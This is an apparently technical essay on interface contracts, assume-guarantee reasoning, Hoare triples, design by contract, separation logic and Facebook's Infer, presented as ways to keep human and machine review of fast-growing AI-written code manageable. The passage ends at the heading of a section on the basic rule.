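# Interface Contracts and Assume-Guarantee Reasoning as Ways to Review AI Work Part by Part

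## What local review is and how review cost depends on dependencies

An interface contract states explicitly what one part of a larger work may assume and what it must deliver. Programmers have attached contracts to functions for decades. Assume-guarantee reasoning extends the idea to components that run at the same time and rely on each other's behavior. With either technique, a reviewer can check each part against its own contract without reading the rest, then combine the results into a claim about the whole. Both techniques are relevant to AI work because AI now produces long pieces of work, especially code, faster than people can check them.

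Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said easier. For 47%, changes were too large to review comfortably at least half the time. Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. They call line-by-line human review at that speed "incredibly difficult if not impossible". People read no faster than they did before AI-assisted coding. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that nobody planned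 for this problem because a senior engineer used to read code faster than a junior could write it, so review kept pace by accident.

Dependencies make a large volume of code even harder to review. A line that calls a function is right only if that function does what the line needs, which may depend on another function elsewhere. One developer told Newman and colleagues that at the current rate of change it is very difficult to know the interdependencies. Another worked on a team where several unfinished changes depended on one another, so nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do. If checking each part means understanding every part beneath it, the effort of review grows much faster than the amount of work being reviewed.

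### The terms, in one small program

Suppose a program reads a log of whole-number temperatures and reports how far the worst one was from a target. It has three functions:

```
abs(x)
  requires  nothing
  ensures   result is at least 0, and is either x or -x
  changes   nothing

worst_error(readings, target)
  requires  readings has at least one entry
  ensures   result is the largest distance between target and any reading
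  changes   nothing

report(log, target)
  requires  nothing
  ensures   prints the worst error, then the readings in the order taken;
            prints "no data" if the log is empty
  changes   only the printed page
```

Each function is a module, which is a part of a larger work that someone can write and check as a unit. In other kinds of work, a module might be a component, a lemma or a section. The dependency graph shows which modules rely on which others. Here it is a chain, because `report` calls `worst_error`, which calls `abs`. The listing gives each module's contract but omits its body, the code that implements the contract.

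A contract for a function has up to three parts. The precondition (`requires`) is what must hold when another module calls the function, and the postcondition (`ensures`) is what will then hold when the function returns. The frame condition (`changes`) lists what the function may alter, and everything else must stay the same. For example, suppose someone writes `worst_error` by sorting the readings in place and taking the most extreme one. The function returns the right number, so the postcondition holds, but `report` then prints the readings in the wrong order. The frame condition rules out this implementation. ESBMC's *Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, the documentation of a program-checking tool, attributes most of the value of contracts to the frame condition, because whatever was established about the rest of the program before the call still holds afterward.

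Local review means checking a module using only its body, its own contract and the contracts of the modules it uses directly. To review `worst_error`, someone reads its loop, its contract and the contract of `abs`, but not the body of `abs`. The reviewer of `report` must also check that it tests for an empty log before calling `worst_error`, because `worst_error` assumes a list with at least one entry. Discharging an assumption means showing that the rest of the system behaves as the assumption requires. For components that run at the same time, the usual terms are assumption and guarantee instead of precondition and postcondition.

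A verifier is a program that checks mechanically whether a module meets its contract, or whether a proof is valid. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that does local review. When it checks one method (Dafny's word for this kind of function), it ignores the bodies of all other methods and uses only their contracts. Dafny's introductory guide includes an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A caller cannot prove from this contract that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even though the body returns 3, because a body that always returned 0 would also meet the contract. A contract so weak that wrong work also satisfies it is called vacuous. If `abs` in the temperature program had this weak contract, the check of `worst_error` would fail, because the contract would allow a distance of zero for every reading.

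The whole-system specification is the contract of the finished work and states what its user wants from it. Here it is the contract of `report`. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked result to hold. It includes the specification, the verifier and the model of the environment, such as the assumption that the log lists readings in the order the sensor took them. The Dafny guide notes that a proof shows code matches its annotations, but assumes that the annotations are correct.

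### Counting the lines

Concern about how quickly review effort grows long predates AI. Dijkstra argued in *On Understanding Programs* that we can build really large programs only if the effort of understanding one grows no faster than its length. If the best we can manage is growth with the square of the length, he wrote, we had better admit defeat.

Dijkstra's example is a program of N if-then-else statements in a row. A reader can summarize each statement separately, taking two steps to establish that its two branches amount to a single overall effect. These summaries do the job of contracts. Establishing them takes 2N steps, and following the N effects in sequence takes N more, for a total of 3N. A reader who skips the summaries has to trace every route through the program, and there are 2^N routes of N steps each. For N = 20, the totals are 60 steps with summaries and about 21 million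 without. Nobody reads programs the second way on purpose, and Dijkstra expected the reader to protest. He replied that any improvement on it brings the summaries back in.

The same comparison works in lines of text. Take n modules, each with a body of b lines, a contract of c lines and d direct dependencies. Local review reads each body, each module's own contract and the contracts of whatever it uses, so the cost is about

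n(b + c + dc)

plus one check that the result meets the whole-system specification. The figures below leave that last check out, assume bodies of 200 lines and contracts of 10, and treat every line as equally hard to read, which of course it isn't. They are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Way of checking | Lines read, 100 modules | Lines read, 1,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, re-reading everything below each module | 1,010,000 | 100,100,000 |
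| Chain, local review | 21,990 | 219,990 |
| Reading each body once and remembering all of it | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Local review, each module using a tenth of the others | about 31,000 | about 1,210,000 |

In the chain of 100 modules, each module uses only the one below it. A reviewer who rereads all the lower modules when checking each one reads one body for the bottom module, two for the next, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050 bodies of 200 lines each. A reviewer working locally reads 100 bodies and 100 contracts, then rereads 99 of the contracts when checking the modules that rely on them.

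The million-line figure overstates the advantage of local review, though, because it assumes the reader starts afresh each time, which nobody has to do. A reader with perfect memory would need to read only 20,000 lines, slightly fewer than local review needs. If each line is read only once, contracts add to the reading without saving any.

Contracts reduce how much a reviewer must hold in mind. Checking one module in the chain takes about 220 lines, while the perfect reader may need all 20,000 in view to judge the top module. Any two of 100 modules might interact, which makes 4,950 pairs to consider, but in a chain with contracts only 99 boundaries matter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which attention limits review, and the size of a change and its spread across files affect both the reviewer's load and the defects found. That fits the argument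 but is not a direct test of contracts. A language model that takes in a whole codebase at once is closer to the perfect reader than any person is, so the benefit is probably smaller when a model does the reviewing.

Contracts reduce review work more when code changes after the first review. Suppose someone rewrites the body of the bottom module but leaves its contract alone. Under local review, only that module needs checking again, at 210 lines. Without contracts, the new body might break any of the 99 modules above it, so a careful reviewer has to read 20,000 lines again. If the contract changes too, the review extends to the modules that use it directly, and goes further only if their contracts also have to change. AI agents revise code constantly, so most of the benefit of contracts probably comes from these later reviews.

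### When the cost stays linear

The formula grows in proportion to n only if d and c stay constant. The last row of the table shows what happens when d grows. If each module uses a tenth of the others, a reviewer of a 100-module work reads 10 outside contracts per module. With 1,000 modules, the reviewer reads 100 outside contracts, or 1,000 lines, to check a 200-line body. The reviewer can still check one module at a time, but a work ten times as long takes 39 times as much reading.

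Researchers can measure whether real work looks like the chain or like that last row. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped the dependencies inside the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser, compared the two structures, and tracked how Mozilla's changed over time. A larger and more recent case is Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, a language in which people write proofs that a computer checks. A theorem's statement acts as its contract and the proof as its body. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted every dependency among the library's 308,129 declarations, which are its theorems and definitions. The median declaration uses 19 others directly, the mean is 27, and the maximum is 522. Lean inserts about three quarters of these links automatically, so roughly seven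 per declaration come from what the author wrote.

So a very large body of checked work can have few dependencies per module. But this evidence is a single snapshot of Mathlib from February 2026, so we can't tell from it whether that number held steady as the library grew. Mathlib's files import a median of three other files, but 92.2% of the dependencies between files run through chains of imports rather than direct imports, so counting import lines underestimates d.

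Li and colleagues attribute the low count to a cognitive limit on how many premises people can work with in one proof. If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect AI provers to keep the count low, and they offer their figures partly as a baseline for detecting an increase. They found no similar limit on how many declarations can rely on a single one, and 89,936 rely on the declaration that handles numerals. The number of modules a module uses determines how much work its first review takes, but the number that use it determines how much work a change to its contract creates.

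The amount a reviewer must read depends as much on the length of the contracts as on the number of dependencies. *Modular Specification and Verification*, a textbook chapter on checking Java programs, warns that contracts bring their advantages only if they avoid implementation details. Suppose every contract in the chain has to repeat the one below it and add ten lines of its own, as might happen if each one lists everything that any lower module can alter. With 100 modules, the bottom contract is 10 lines long and the top one is 1,000. Local review of all 100 then requires reading 120,000 lines, six times the length of the code, and local review of 1,000 modules requires reading 10.2 million. Measurements of how long contracts get in practice come later.

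The last requirement is a final check that takes little effort. In the temperature program it takes almost none, because the top function's contract is already the whole-system specification. Components that run side by side may have no top module, and then somebody must show that all the assumptions and guarantees fit together. If that means comparing every pair of ten-line contracts, 100 modules require 99,000 lines of reading, which removes most of the benefit of local review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which coordination time for integration grows faster than individual output, so this is a plausible concern for AI-assisted teams.

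### Who checks the modules

Review time that grows in proportion to the code may still be too much. If people check every module, twelve times the code takes twelve times the reviewing hours even when every condition holds, and Anthropic's repository saw about a twelvefold rise in four months. Contracts can keep human review time from growing faster than the code, but they cannot make human reviewers keep up with that growth.

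A verifier reduces the reading even further. Suppose a verifier has checked all three functions in the temperature program. A person who wants to rely on the program then only has to read the contract of `report` and be satisfied with the trusted base. They don't need to read the contract of `abs`, because if it were too weak, the check of `worst_error` would have failed, and if it were too strong, the check of the body of `abs` would have failed. Mistakes in the inner contracts cause failed checks, so they cannot make the final claim false. Whether the program has 100 modules or 1,000, a person has to read the specification and do whatever it takes to trust the base, and neither task has to grow in proportion to the code.

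The review effort can therefore be far less than linear, but it isn't always. A program with a thousand distinct features needs a specification that covers all of them. Reviewers also have to read the definitions a specification relies on to know what its terms mean. Li and colleagues found that declarations in Mathlib have a median of 7 layers of definitions beneath them, and a maximum of 60.

Machine checking also closes a gap in human review. One reviewer may check a body against one understanding of its contract, while another checks the caller against a different one. For example, one could read "distance" in the contract of `worst_error` as a positive number and the other as a signed difference, and both reviews would pass. Appel and colleagues (2017), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, want specifications to be two-sided, so that a component's implementers and users work from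 the same formal text. *Function Contracts*, a design proposal for a tool that checks Rust programs, notes that programmers already replace a function with a simplified stand-in when they analyse its callers. Unless the stand-in is checked against the real code, they are relying on what the proposal calls "blind trust".

Unlike a verifier in this sense, an AI reviewer gives an opinion about the code, which may be wrong in ways that a valid proof is not. Such opinions can still be useful. Wang and colleagues describe a process in which AI agents look for bugs, other agents vote on the findings, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into the Claude Code product more than doubled, while the share that had to be undone fell by more than 40%. This result did not depend on proving each module against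 a contract. However, the share undone reflects only faults that somebody noticed, and both figures come from the company that sells the tool. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty in keeping up than those who did not, possibly because people with the most to review were more likely to use it.

There are three competing views of contracts. The most optimistic is that they keep review effort linear in the size of the work, or lower with a verifier, and that AI systems should supply them routinely. A more sceptical view accepts that reasoning but doubts its assumptions, because contracts become long and somebody has to write and judge them, so the total work doesn't shrink. The third view is that all the checks may succeed and still miss serious failures, because those failures lie in what the contracts omit. Which view is nearest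 the truth depends on how large contracts grow in real systems, whether people judge them more reliably than they judge code, and whether AI systems can write meaningful contracts that fit together. Whether anyone should require contracts also depends on how much quality, speed or range of tasks is lost when an AI system must produce its work in a reviewable form.

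## The case for contracts between functions and classes

Contracts save reviewers effort only if they leave out implementation details, and whether they can do so depends on how the work is divided. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, complained that advocates of modular programming usually didn't say where to divide a program. He proposed that each module should hide a decision that is difficult or likely to change.

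Parnas's example is a program that makes a keyword index. It reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The line "Birds eat seeds" also appears as "eat seeds Birds" and "seeds Birds eat", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

He first divides the program by processing step. An input module packs the text into memory, four characters to a machine word. A rotation module builds a table of where each rotation starts, a sorting module puts the table in order, and an output module prints the result. A small control module runs the others in sequence. The modules pass data through shared tables, so the exact layout of those tables is the interface between them.

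The alternative design adds a line-storage module, and the others reach the text only through its functions. For example, `CHAR(r,w,c)` returns character c of word w in line r. The rotation module offers similar functions, as though it held one long list of rotations, and no other module can tell whether it stores that list or works out each character on request. Parnas compared how five plausible changes would affect the two designs:

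| Decision that might change | Modules affected if divided by step | Modules affected if divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keep all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack four characters to a word | All | Line storage |
| Index the rotations instead of storing them in full | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sort the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

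Both designs could compile to the same running program, so the difference matters only to people who change or study the program. Parnas argued that nobody can understand the output module of the step-by-step design without knowing something about sorting, rotation and input, because the algorithms in those modules constrain the tables that the output module reads. He called this a subjective judgment, and his example is a program a good programmer could write in a week or two. The table is firmer evidence, since anyone can check it against the two designs.

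Parnas also found a mistake in his preferred design. The rotation module's contract fixed the order of the rotations, although the rest of the program didn't need a fixed order. This requirement ruled out a version that produces the rotations already in alphabetical order and leaves the sorting module with nothing to do. So a contract can specify too much as well as too little. The design could also run slowly because it makes so many small function calls. Parnas suggested a tool that would insert the code of small functions where the program uses them, which compilers now do routinely.

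### Checking a call without reading the function

Three years earlier, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) had set out a logic for proving such contracts. Its basic statement, now written {P} C {Q} and called a Hoare triple, means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterward. Code that loops forever therefore satisfies every triple, so someone has to prove separately that the code stops. Dafny requires this proof by default.

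Triples combine by simple rules. If {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q} both hold, then running C1 followed by C2 takes P to Q. A triple also stays true if someone replaces P with a condition that implies it, or Q with a condition that follows from it.

These rules lead to a rule for calls. Once someone has proved that a function's postcondition holds after its body runs if its precondition held before, a reviewer can rely on the postcondition at any call where the precondition is shown to hold. If a function is called from 50 places, reviewers check its body once and its precondition 50 times. Hoare left subroutines out of his formal rules, but he described using the proof of a subroutine as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it. He added that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion.

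Binary search illustrates the rule. It finds a value in a list by halving the range at every step, so it works only if the list is sorted. The search below follows a Dafny example in course notes from the University of Porto. A second function, `lookup`, sorts a list before searching it.

```
sort(a)
  requires  nothing
  ensures   a is in ascending order and has the same entries as before
  changes   a

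find(a, v)
  requires  a is in ascending order
  ensures   if the result is 0 or more, v is at that position in a;
            if the result is negative, v is nowhere in a
  changes   nothing

    low := 0;  high := length of a
    while low < high
        mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
        if a[mid] < v        low := mid + 1
        else if a[mid] > v   high := mid
        else                 return mid
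    return -1

lookup(a, v)
  requires  nothing
  ensures   the result is true exactly when v was in a at the start
  changes   a

    sort(a)
    i := find(a, v)
    return (i >= 0)
```

The reviewer of `find` assumes that the list is sorted and must show that the loop establishes the postcondition. The usual method is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every iteration. Here the invariant is that v does not appear before `low`, or at or after `high`.

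- At the start, the range from `low` to `high` covers the whole list, so there are no positions outside it and the invariant holds.
- If a[mid] is less than v, every earlier entry is also less than v, because the list is in order. Moving `low` past `mid` therefore keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning applies to `high` when a[mid] is greater than v.
- If a[mid] equals v, the function returns a position that holds v, as promised.
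- The range shrinks every round, so the loop must end. If it ends without finding v, the range is empty, and by the invariant v is nowhere in the list.

The second step depends on the precondition. If a caller passes the unsorted list [5, 1, 3] and searches for 5, `find` returns -1 even though 5 is the first entry. The fault is in the caller, so `find` doesn't need fixing.

The reviewer of `lookup` doesn't have to prove anything before the call to `sort`. After the call, the list is in ascending order, as `find` requires. The result of `find` shows whether v is in the sorted list. To conclude that v was in the original list, the reviewer also needs the guarantees that `sort` keeps the same entries and `find` changes nothing. If the contract for `sort` guaranteed only ascending order, it could be met trivially, and the check of `lookup` would fail.

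The reviewer of `lookup` doesn't need to read the loop in `find` or know which sorting method `sort` uses, and the reviewer of `find` doesn't need to know what sorted the list.

The proof also assumes that numbers behave as they do in mathematics. In a language with 32-bit integers, `low + high` can exceed the largest number available once a list has more than about a billion entries. Hoare showed that machines differ in how they treat such overflow, and he wanted any proof that relies on one treatment to list it among the preconditions.

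Programmers already write such contracts informally. The documentation for Go's binary search requires the list to be in increasing order, and Viper's *Binary Search*, a tutorial on program verification, turns that documentation into a formal contract. The Go version guarantees the earliest position of the value, while the Porto version may return any matching position. A reviewer can tell from the contracts alone that a caller needing the first match can use only the Go version.

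### Obligations, benefits and blame

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made contracts into a method for everyday programming, built into his language Eiffel. His model was a commercial agreement. A courier in Paris promises delivery within four hours, and the customer pays 100 francs and hands over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms. Each party's obligation is the other's benefit. For `find`, the agreement looks like this:

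| | Obligations | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Client (the caller) | Supply a list in ascending order | Gets the position of v, or learns that v is absent |
| Supplier (`find`) | Return a position holding v, or a negative number if there is none | Need not handle lists that are out of order |

Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a client only has to meet the stated obligations to be entitled to the result. Local review depends on this rule. If `find` also required a list of fewer than 1,000 entries but its contract left that out, a reviewer could correctly check every caller against the contract and the program could still fail.

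The table also shows who is at fault. If a precondition is false at the call, the client has a bug, and if the precondition is true but the postcondition is false, the supplier has one. A reviewer investigating a failure therefore knows which module to check.

Meyer uses the same division of responsibility to argue against defensive programming, the textbook advice that every function should check its inputs even when its callers have already done so. He argues that the extra checks are also code, so they add complexity and more places for mistakes, which then seem to call for further checks. His rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in a test inside the body, never both. If many callers would handle a bad value in the same way, the function should accept the value and handle it. If they would handle it differently, the condition belongs in the precondition, because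 no single response would suit them all. For example, the right response to an attempt to remove an item from an empty general-purpose stack depends on what the caller is using the stack for.

Meyer argues that callers need not all repeat the test, because each must guarantee the condition but can sometimes do so without testing it. `lookup` never tests whether its list is in order, because the call to `sort` has just ensured that it is.

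This argument is strongest when a verifier has proved that every call meets the precondition, because a second check is then redundant. Without that proof, a caller's mistake may pass unnoticed if the check is removed, as with the list [5, 1, 3]. Data from outside the program must always be tested, since no contract binds the person who typed it. Meyer notes that preconditions need a different interpretation when parts run at the same time, because another client may fill a queue between the test for space and the call that uses that space.

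Eiffel can check contracts while the program runs. A programmer chooses how much to check, from nothing to every assertion, and a violation raises an exception, which stops normal execution. By default Eiffel checks only preconditions. Meyer's reason is that library code has usually had more testing than the new code calling it, so most mistakes will show up as bad arguments.

Run-time checks are easy to adopt, but they cover only the inputs that occur. They can also be slow. Binary search needs at most 20 rounds to search a million entries, while confirming that the entries are in order takes 999,999 comparisons. A static proof covers every permitted input and adds nothing to the running time. However, a verifier can reject correct code because it fails to find the proof, and the guide to Dafny warns that it can be hard to tell this from a real mistake. Eiffel Software cites the Ariane rocket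 failure as an example of what happens without contracts, although others dispute that interpretation.

Contracts can also apply to a whole class, which is a kind of object together with the functions that work on it. A class invariant is a property that every object of the class must have after it is created and whenever one of the class's public functions finishes. Meyer's example is a tree in which each node's children must point back to that node as their parent. A function may break the invariant while it runs, as long as it restores the invariant before returning. The programmer writes the invariant once, and in effect it becomes part of the precondition and postcondition of every public function.

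Class invariants can make other contracts shorter. Suppose a `SortedList` class has the invariant that its entries are in ascending order. The reviewer of the class checks that new lists are sorted and that adding or removing entries keeps them sorted. `find` can then rely on the order without a precondition, so its callers have nothing to prove.

### When a subclass takes over the work

In object-oriented languages, a programmer can define a subclass that inherits the functions of an existing class and replaces some of them. Code written for the original class may then receive an object of a subclass, perhaps written years later, even though the code's reviewer saw only the original contract.

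To make substitution safe, Liskov and Wing (1994) require in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* that any property provable about objects of a type also be true of objects of its subtypes. Meyer compares the subclass to a subcontractor, who must honor the main contractor's promises. A replacement function may therefore weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but never the reverse.

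A subclass could weaken the precondition of `find` by accepting lists in any order, or strengthen the postcondition by guaranteeing the earliest match. Existing callers would still get everything they relied on. A subclass that rejected lists with repeated entries would strengthen the precondition, and calls that had passed review could fail.

San José State University's *The Liskov Substitution Principle (LSP)* gives an example of a broken postcondition. A bag is a collection that may hold the same value several times, and `Set` is written as a subclass of it that ignores values already present. Another function adds 10 to a bag twice, and its postcondition is that the number of tens goes up by two. This holds for an ordinary bag but fails for a set, even though the function's code hasn't changed.

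With 50 calls to a class and 10 subclasses, 500 combinations of call and subclass might occur. If this rule holds, reviewers need only 60 checks, one for each call and each subclass against the original contract. Eiffel builds the rule into its syntax. Callers of a replacement function must meet either the old precondition or the new one, and the function must meet both the old and new postconditions, so a programmer can't strengthen the precondition or weaken the postcondition.

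*Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* reported that no existing tool for monitoring contracts at run time assigned blame correctly when the fault lay in the class hierarchy. The paper proposed a solution for Java based on behavioral subtyping.

Liskov and Wing also showed why rules about matching functions are not enough. Suppose a subclass adds a new function, and two parts of a program hold the same object under different names. One part treats it as the original class, while the other uses the new function to change it in a way the original class never allows. To prevent this, they require the contract to state what must stay true throughout the object's life, such as that a bag's maximum size never changes. A stack with an extra function that replaces its top item can still count as a kind of bag, because replacing the item does not change the maximum size.

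### Memory that two parts share

The same problem affects ordinary functions. Frame conditions limit what a function may change, but the reviewer also has to know about aliases, which are different names for the same memory. *Specification of methods* (Norvell, 2009) gives a function that rearranges an array `a` and has the clause `modifies a[*]`, which permits changes to any entry of `a`. In many languages, writing `original := a` beforehand gives the array a second name instead of copying it, so rearranging `a` also rearranges `original`.

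Hoare listed pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, among the features that present "real difficulty" for his logic. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows that pointers break a seemingly obvious rule that local review of ordinary variables relies on. The rule allows us to infer {P and R} C {Q and R} from {P} C {Q}, provided that C assigns to no variable mentioned in R. Facts about variables that C doesn't change should still hold after C runs.

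Let x and y be pointers. The notation x ↦ 4 means that x holds the address of a memory cell containing 4, and x ↦ – means that the cell may contain anything. The command [x] := 4 writes 4 into the cell. It satisfies this triple:

```
{x ↦ –}   [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4}
```

The rule then allows a reviewer to add an unrelated fact about y:

```
{x ↦ – and y ↦ 3}   [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4 and y ↦ 3}
```

Suppose x and y both hold address 10, and cell 10 contains 3. The precondition is true. The command overwrites cell 10 with 4, so y now points to 4 and the postcondition is false. The command never assigns to the variable y, which still holds address 10, so the condition on the rule does not rule out this case.

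A reviewer could add a clause stating that x and y differ, but the number of such clauses grows quickly. Reynolds gives the example of a short loop that reverses a linked list, a chain of cells in which each points to the next. The proof needs a clause stating that the part already reversed shares no cells with the part still to be reversed. If the program holds one other list, the proof needs more clauses stating that this list shares no cells with either part. With 100 structures, as with 100 modules, there are 4,950 pairs to consider.

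Separation logic replaces these clauses with a single operator. P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts with no cells in common, with P true of one part and R true of the other. Its frame rule is: from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, again provided that C assigns to no variable in R. The two-pointer example becomes:

```
{x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ 3}   [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}
```

If x and y held the same address, one cell would have to be in both parts, which the operator rules out. The precondition would then be false, so the triple doesn't cover that case. Stating that 100 structures are separate takes 99 of these operators.

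The frame rule is valid because triples in separation logic also restrict which memory a program may use. C may use only the memory that P describes and any cells it allocates itself. A program that uses any other memory counts as failing, so if {P} C {Q} holds, C cannot have touched the memory described by R. The rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of describing an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

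O'Hearn (2019), in a review also called *Separation Logic*, shows how the frame rule shortens contracts. The example is a function that deletes a tree by deleting its left branch, then its right branch, then the root. Its contract needs only a tree as the precondition and empty memory as the postcondition, because the frame rule shows that deleting the left branch leaves the right one intact. Without the rule, the contract would also have to describe what the function does not change.

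Contracts take more work to write for programs that share memory on purpose. Reynolds describes a function that copies a tree and also works on structures whose branches overlap. The plain frame rule doesn't apply to overlapping branches because they aren't separate in memory, so he had to add to the contract that anything true of the original structure stays true after the copying.

### Contracts that a tool works out

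All of this assumes somebody writes the contracts. O'Hearn recounts that in 2008 a colleague, Cristiano Calcagno, asked what kept their analysis tools from handling programs of millions of lines. O'Hearn answered that people had to supply the preconditions. Their earlier tool, which started from the top of a program and followed its calls downward, had handled programs of up to about 10,000 lines.

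Their solution was to compute each function's contract from its code. At each step, the tool compares what it has established with what the next command requires. It adds whatever is missing to the function's precondition, and the frame rule carries forward whatever the command leaves alone. O'Hearn calls this bi-abduction. Take a program that makes two cells point at each other, [x] := y followed by [y] := x. The tool starts with an empty precondition. The first command needs a cell at x, so the tool adds x ↦ –. The second needs a cell at y, so it adds y ↦ – and keeps the fact that x now points to y. The result is a complete contract that nobody wrote:

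```
{x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ –}   [x] := y; [y] := x   {x ↦ y ∗ y ↦ x}
```

In experiments the method handled hundreds of thousands of lines of code and a 3-million-line part of Linux. It became the basis of Infer, a bug-finding tool that Facebook acquired in 2013. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) describes a bug that Infer found in code from DuckDuckGo. One function can return null (no object), and another uses an object without checking that it exists. A third function calls both. A tool that looks at one function at a time would miss the bug unless a programmer had added annotations marking which values may be null.

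*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fahndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked in practice. Infer computes a summary of each function and uses it whenever another function calls that one. The summary is a short contract that covers only the properties relevant to the bugs Infer looks for. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer traced one null value along a 61-step path through calls five functions deep. For some kinds of bug, more than half of the fixes involved several functions.

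Infer ran on tens of millions of lines of mobile and server code. It analysed each proposed change without processing the whole codebase and finished within 15 minutes on average, whereas analysing a whole app could take more than an hour. A related tool, Zoncolan, searched over 100 million lines for security faults in less than 30 minutes on one 24-core server. Distefano and colleagues attribute this speed to summaries. The tools visit each function only a few times and can analyse many functions in parallel, and a change to one function doesn't require analysing all the others again. Except where functions call each other in a circle, the total time can be a weighted sum of the times for individual functions. This matches the linear growth in work that contracts are supposed to give a human reviewer.

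O'Hearn considers the ability to analyse only the changes more important than linear running time. A linear-time analysis of the whole program would usually still be too slow to run on each of thousands of daily changes. Speed also affected whether programmers used the results. When Infer ran overnight and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to programmers, almost nobody acted on them. When the same analysis ran during code review, programmers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. By 2019 they had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer found. The tools' own developers reported these figures, and the increase in fixes supports prompt reporting, which summaries made possible, more than it supports contracts themselves.

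In *Formal Methods at Scale*, O'Hearn draws on his experience at Facebook to contrast "pay as you go" verification with an approach in which people specify many interfaces and complete their proofs before they see any benefit. Computed summaries avoid most of that initial work, but they describe what the code does, which may not be what anyone wanted. If a bug made `find` return the wrong position, the summary would describe that behavior, and Infer would report nothing unless the bug led to a crash or another fault it looks for. A person or an AI system would still have to write down that the result should be the position of v.

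## The case for assumptions and guarantees between interacting components

A function's contract describes the call and the return, and assumes that nothing interferes in between. Components that run at the same time can break that assumption. In sequential code, a reviewer who reads `if x > 0` can take x to be positive inside that branch. *Handling expression evaluation under interference* (Hayes, Jones and Meinicke, 2024) explains that copying a test into the reasoning this way needs extra care in concurrent programs, because another component may change x after the test. Some components also never return. A database server runs until someone switches it off, so its postcondition would never apply.

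Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give an example in which two processes together find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```
process A (changes only a)           process B (changes only b)
  repeat forever                       repeat forever
    if a > b then a := a - b             if b > a then b := b - a
```

From a = 12 and b = 8, process A makes a equal to 4, then B makes b equal to 4, and after that neither changes anything. Each test and subtraction happens as one indivisible step. Suppose a programmer rewrites A so that it reads b only once:

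```
    copy := b
    if a > copy then a := a - copy
```

If b could change at any time, the new version might subtract an outdated value. A precondition can't prevent this, because it applies only when A starts, and b may change later. A needs to assume that, throughout its run, b never changes while a is greater than b. The rewrite is then correct, because if a is greater than the copy, it was greater than b when A made the copy, so b has not changed since. B satisfies the assumption because it changes b only when b is greater than a. The reviewer of A needs only that fact about B and can ignore the rest of its code.

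### How the idea developed

Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy (1981) with the first theorem that let components rely on each other. Misra and Chandy studied processes that communicate only by sending messages. They kept the form of the Hoare triple but wrote its conditions about the history of messages so far, so a condition could cover the whole run and not just its start and end. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) used induction on the number of messages to prove safety, meaning that nothing bad happens.

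Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, addressed the harder case of shared variables. Under earlier methods, programmers proved each component correct separately and then proved that the proofs did not interfere. Jones objected that this last step could expose a mistaken assumption after people had done a lot of work that relied on it. He wanted each stage to depend only on already settled specifications, as local review also requires.

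His solution was to add two conditions to the precondition and postcondition. The rely-condition states what interference a component must tolerate, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause. Hayes (2016), in *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency*, defines both as relations between the states before and after one indivisible step. The rely-condition covers every step of the environment, and the guarantee-condition covers every step of the program. Suppose several workers delete numbers from a shared set:

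```
remove(i, s)
  requires    nothing
  relies on   no other worker ever adding to s
  guarantees  no step adds to s, or deletes anything except i
  ensures     i is not in s
```

Other workers may delete other numbers from s while this one runs, so the postcondition cannot be that s is the old set without i, as it would be for a program running alone. The contract instead splits the requirement between the postcondition and the guarantee. Every worker's guarantee implies what the others rely on, so the check of one worker is the same however many workers there are.

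Jones noted that he had demonstrated his method only on a narrow class of problems. It did not yet cover deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever.

In the mid-1980s, Pnueli was the first to write assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The same notation could now express both safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Safety properties alone are not enough, because a system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications*. Pnueli's theorem let components rely on each other for safety properties, but his rule for liveness needed an explicit induction step.

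### The basic rule

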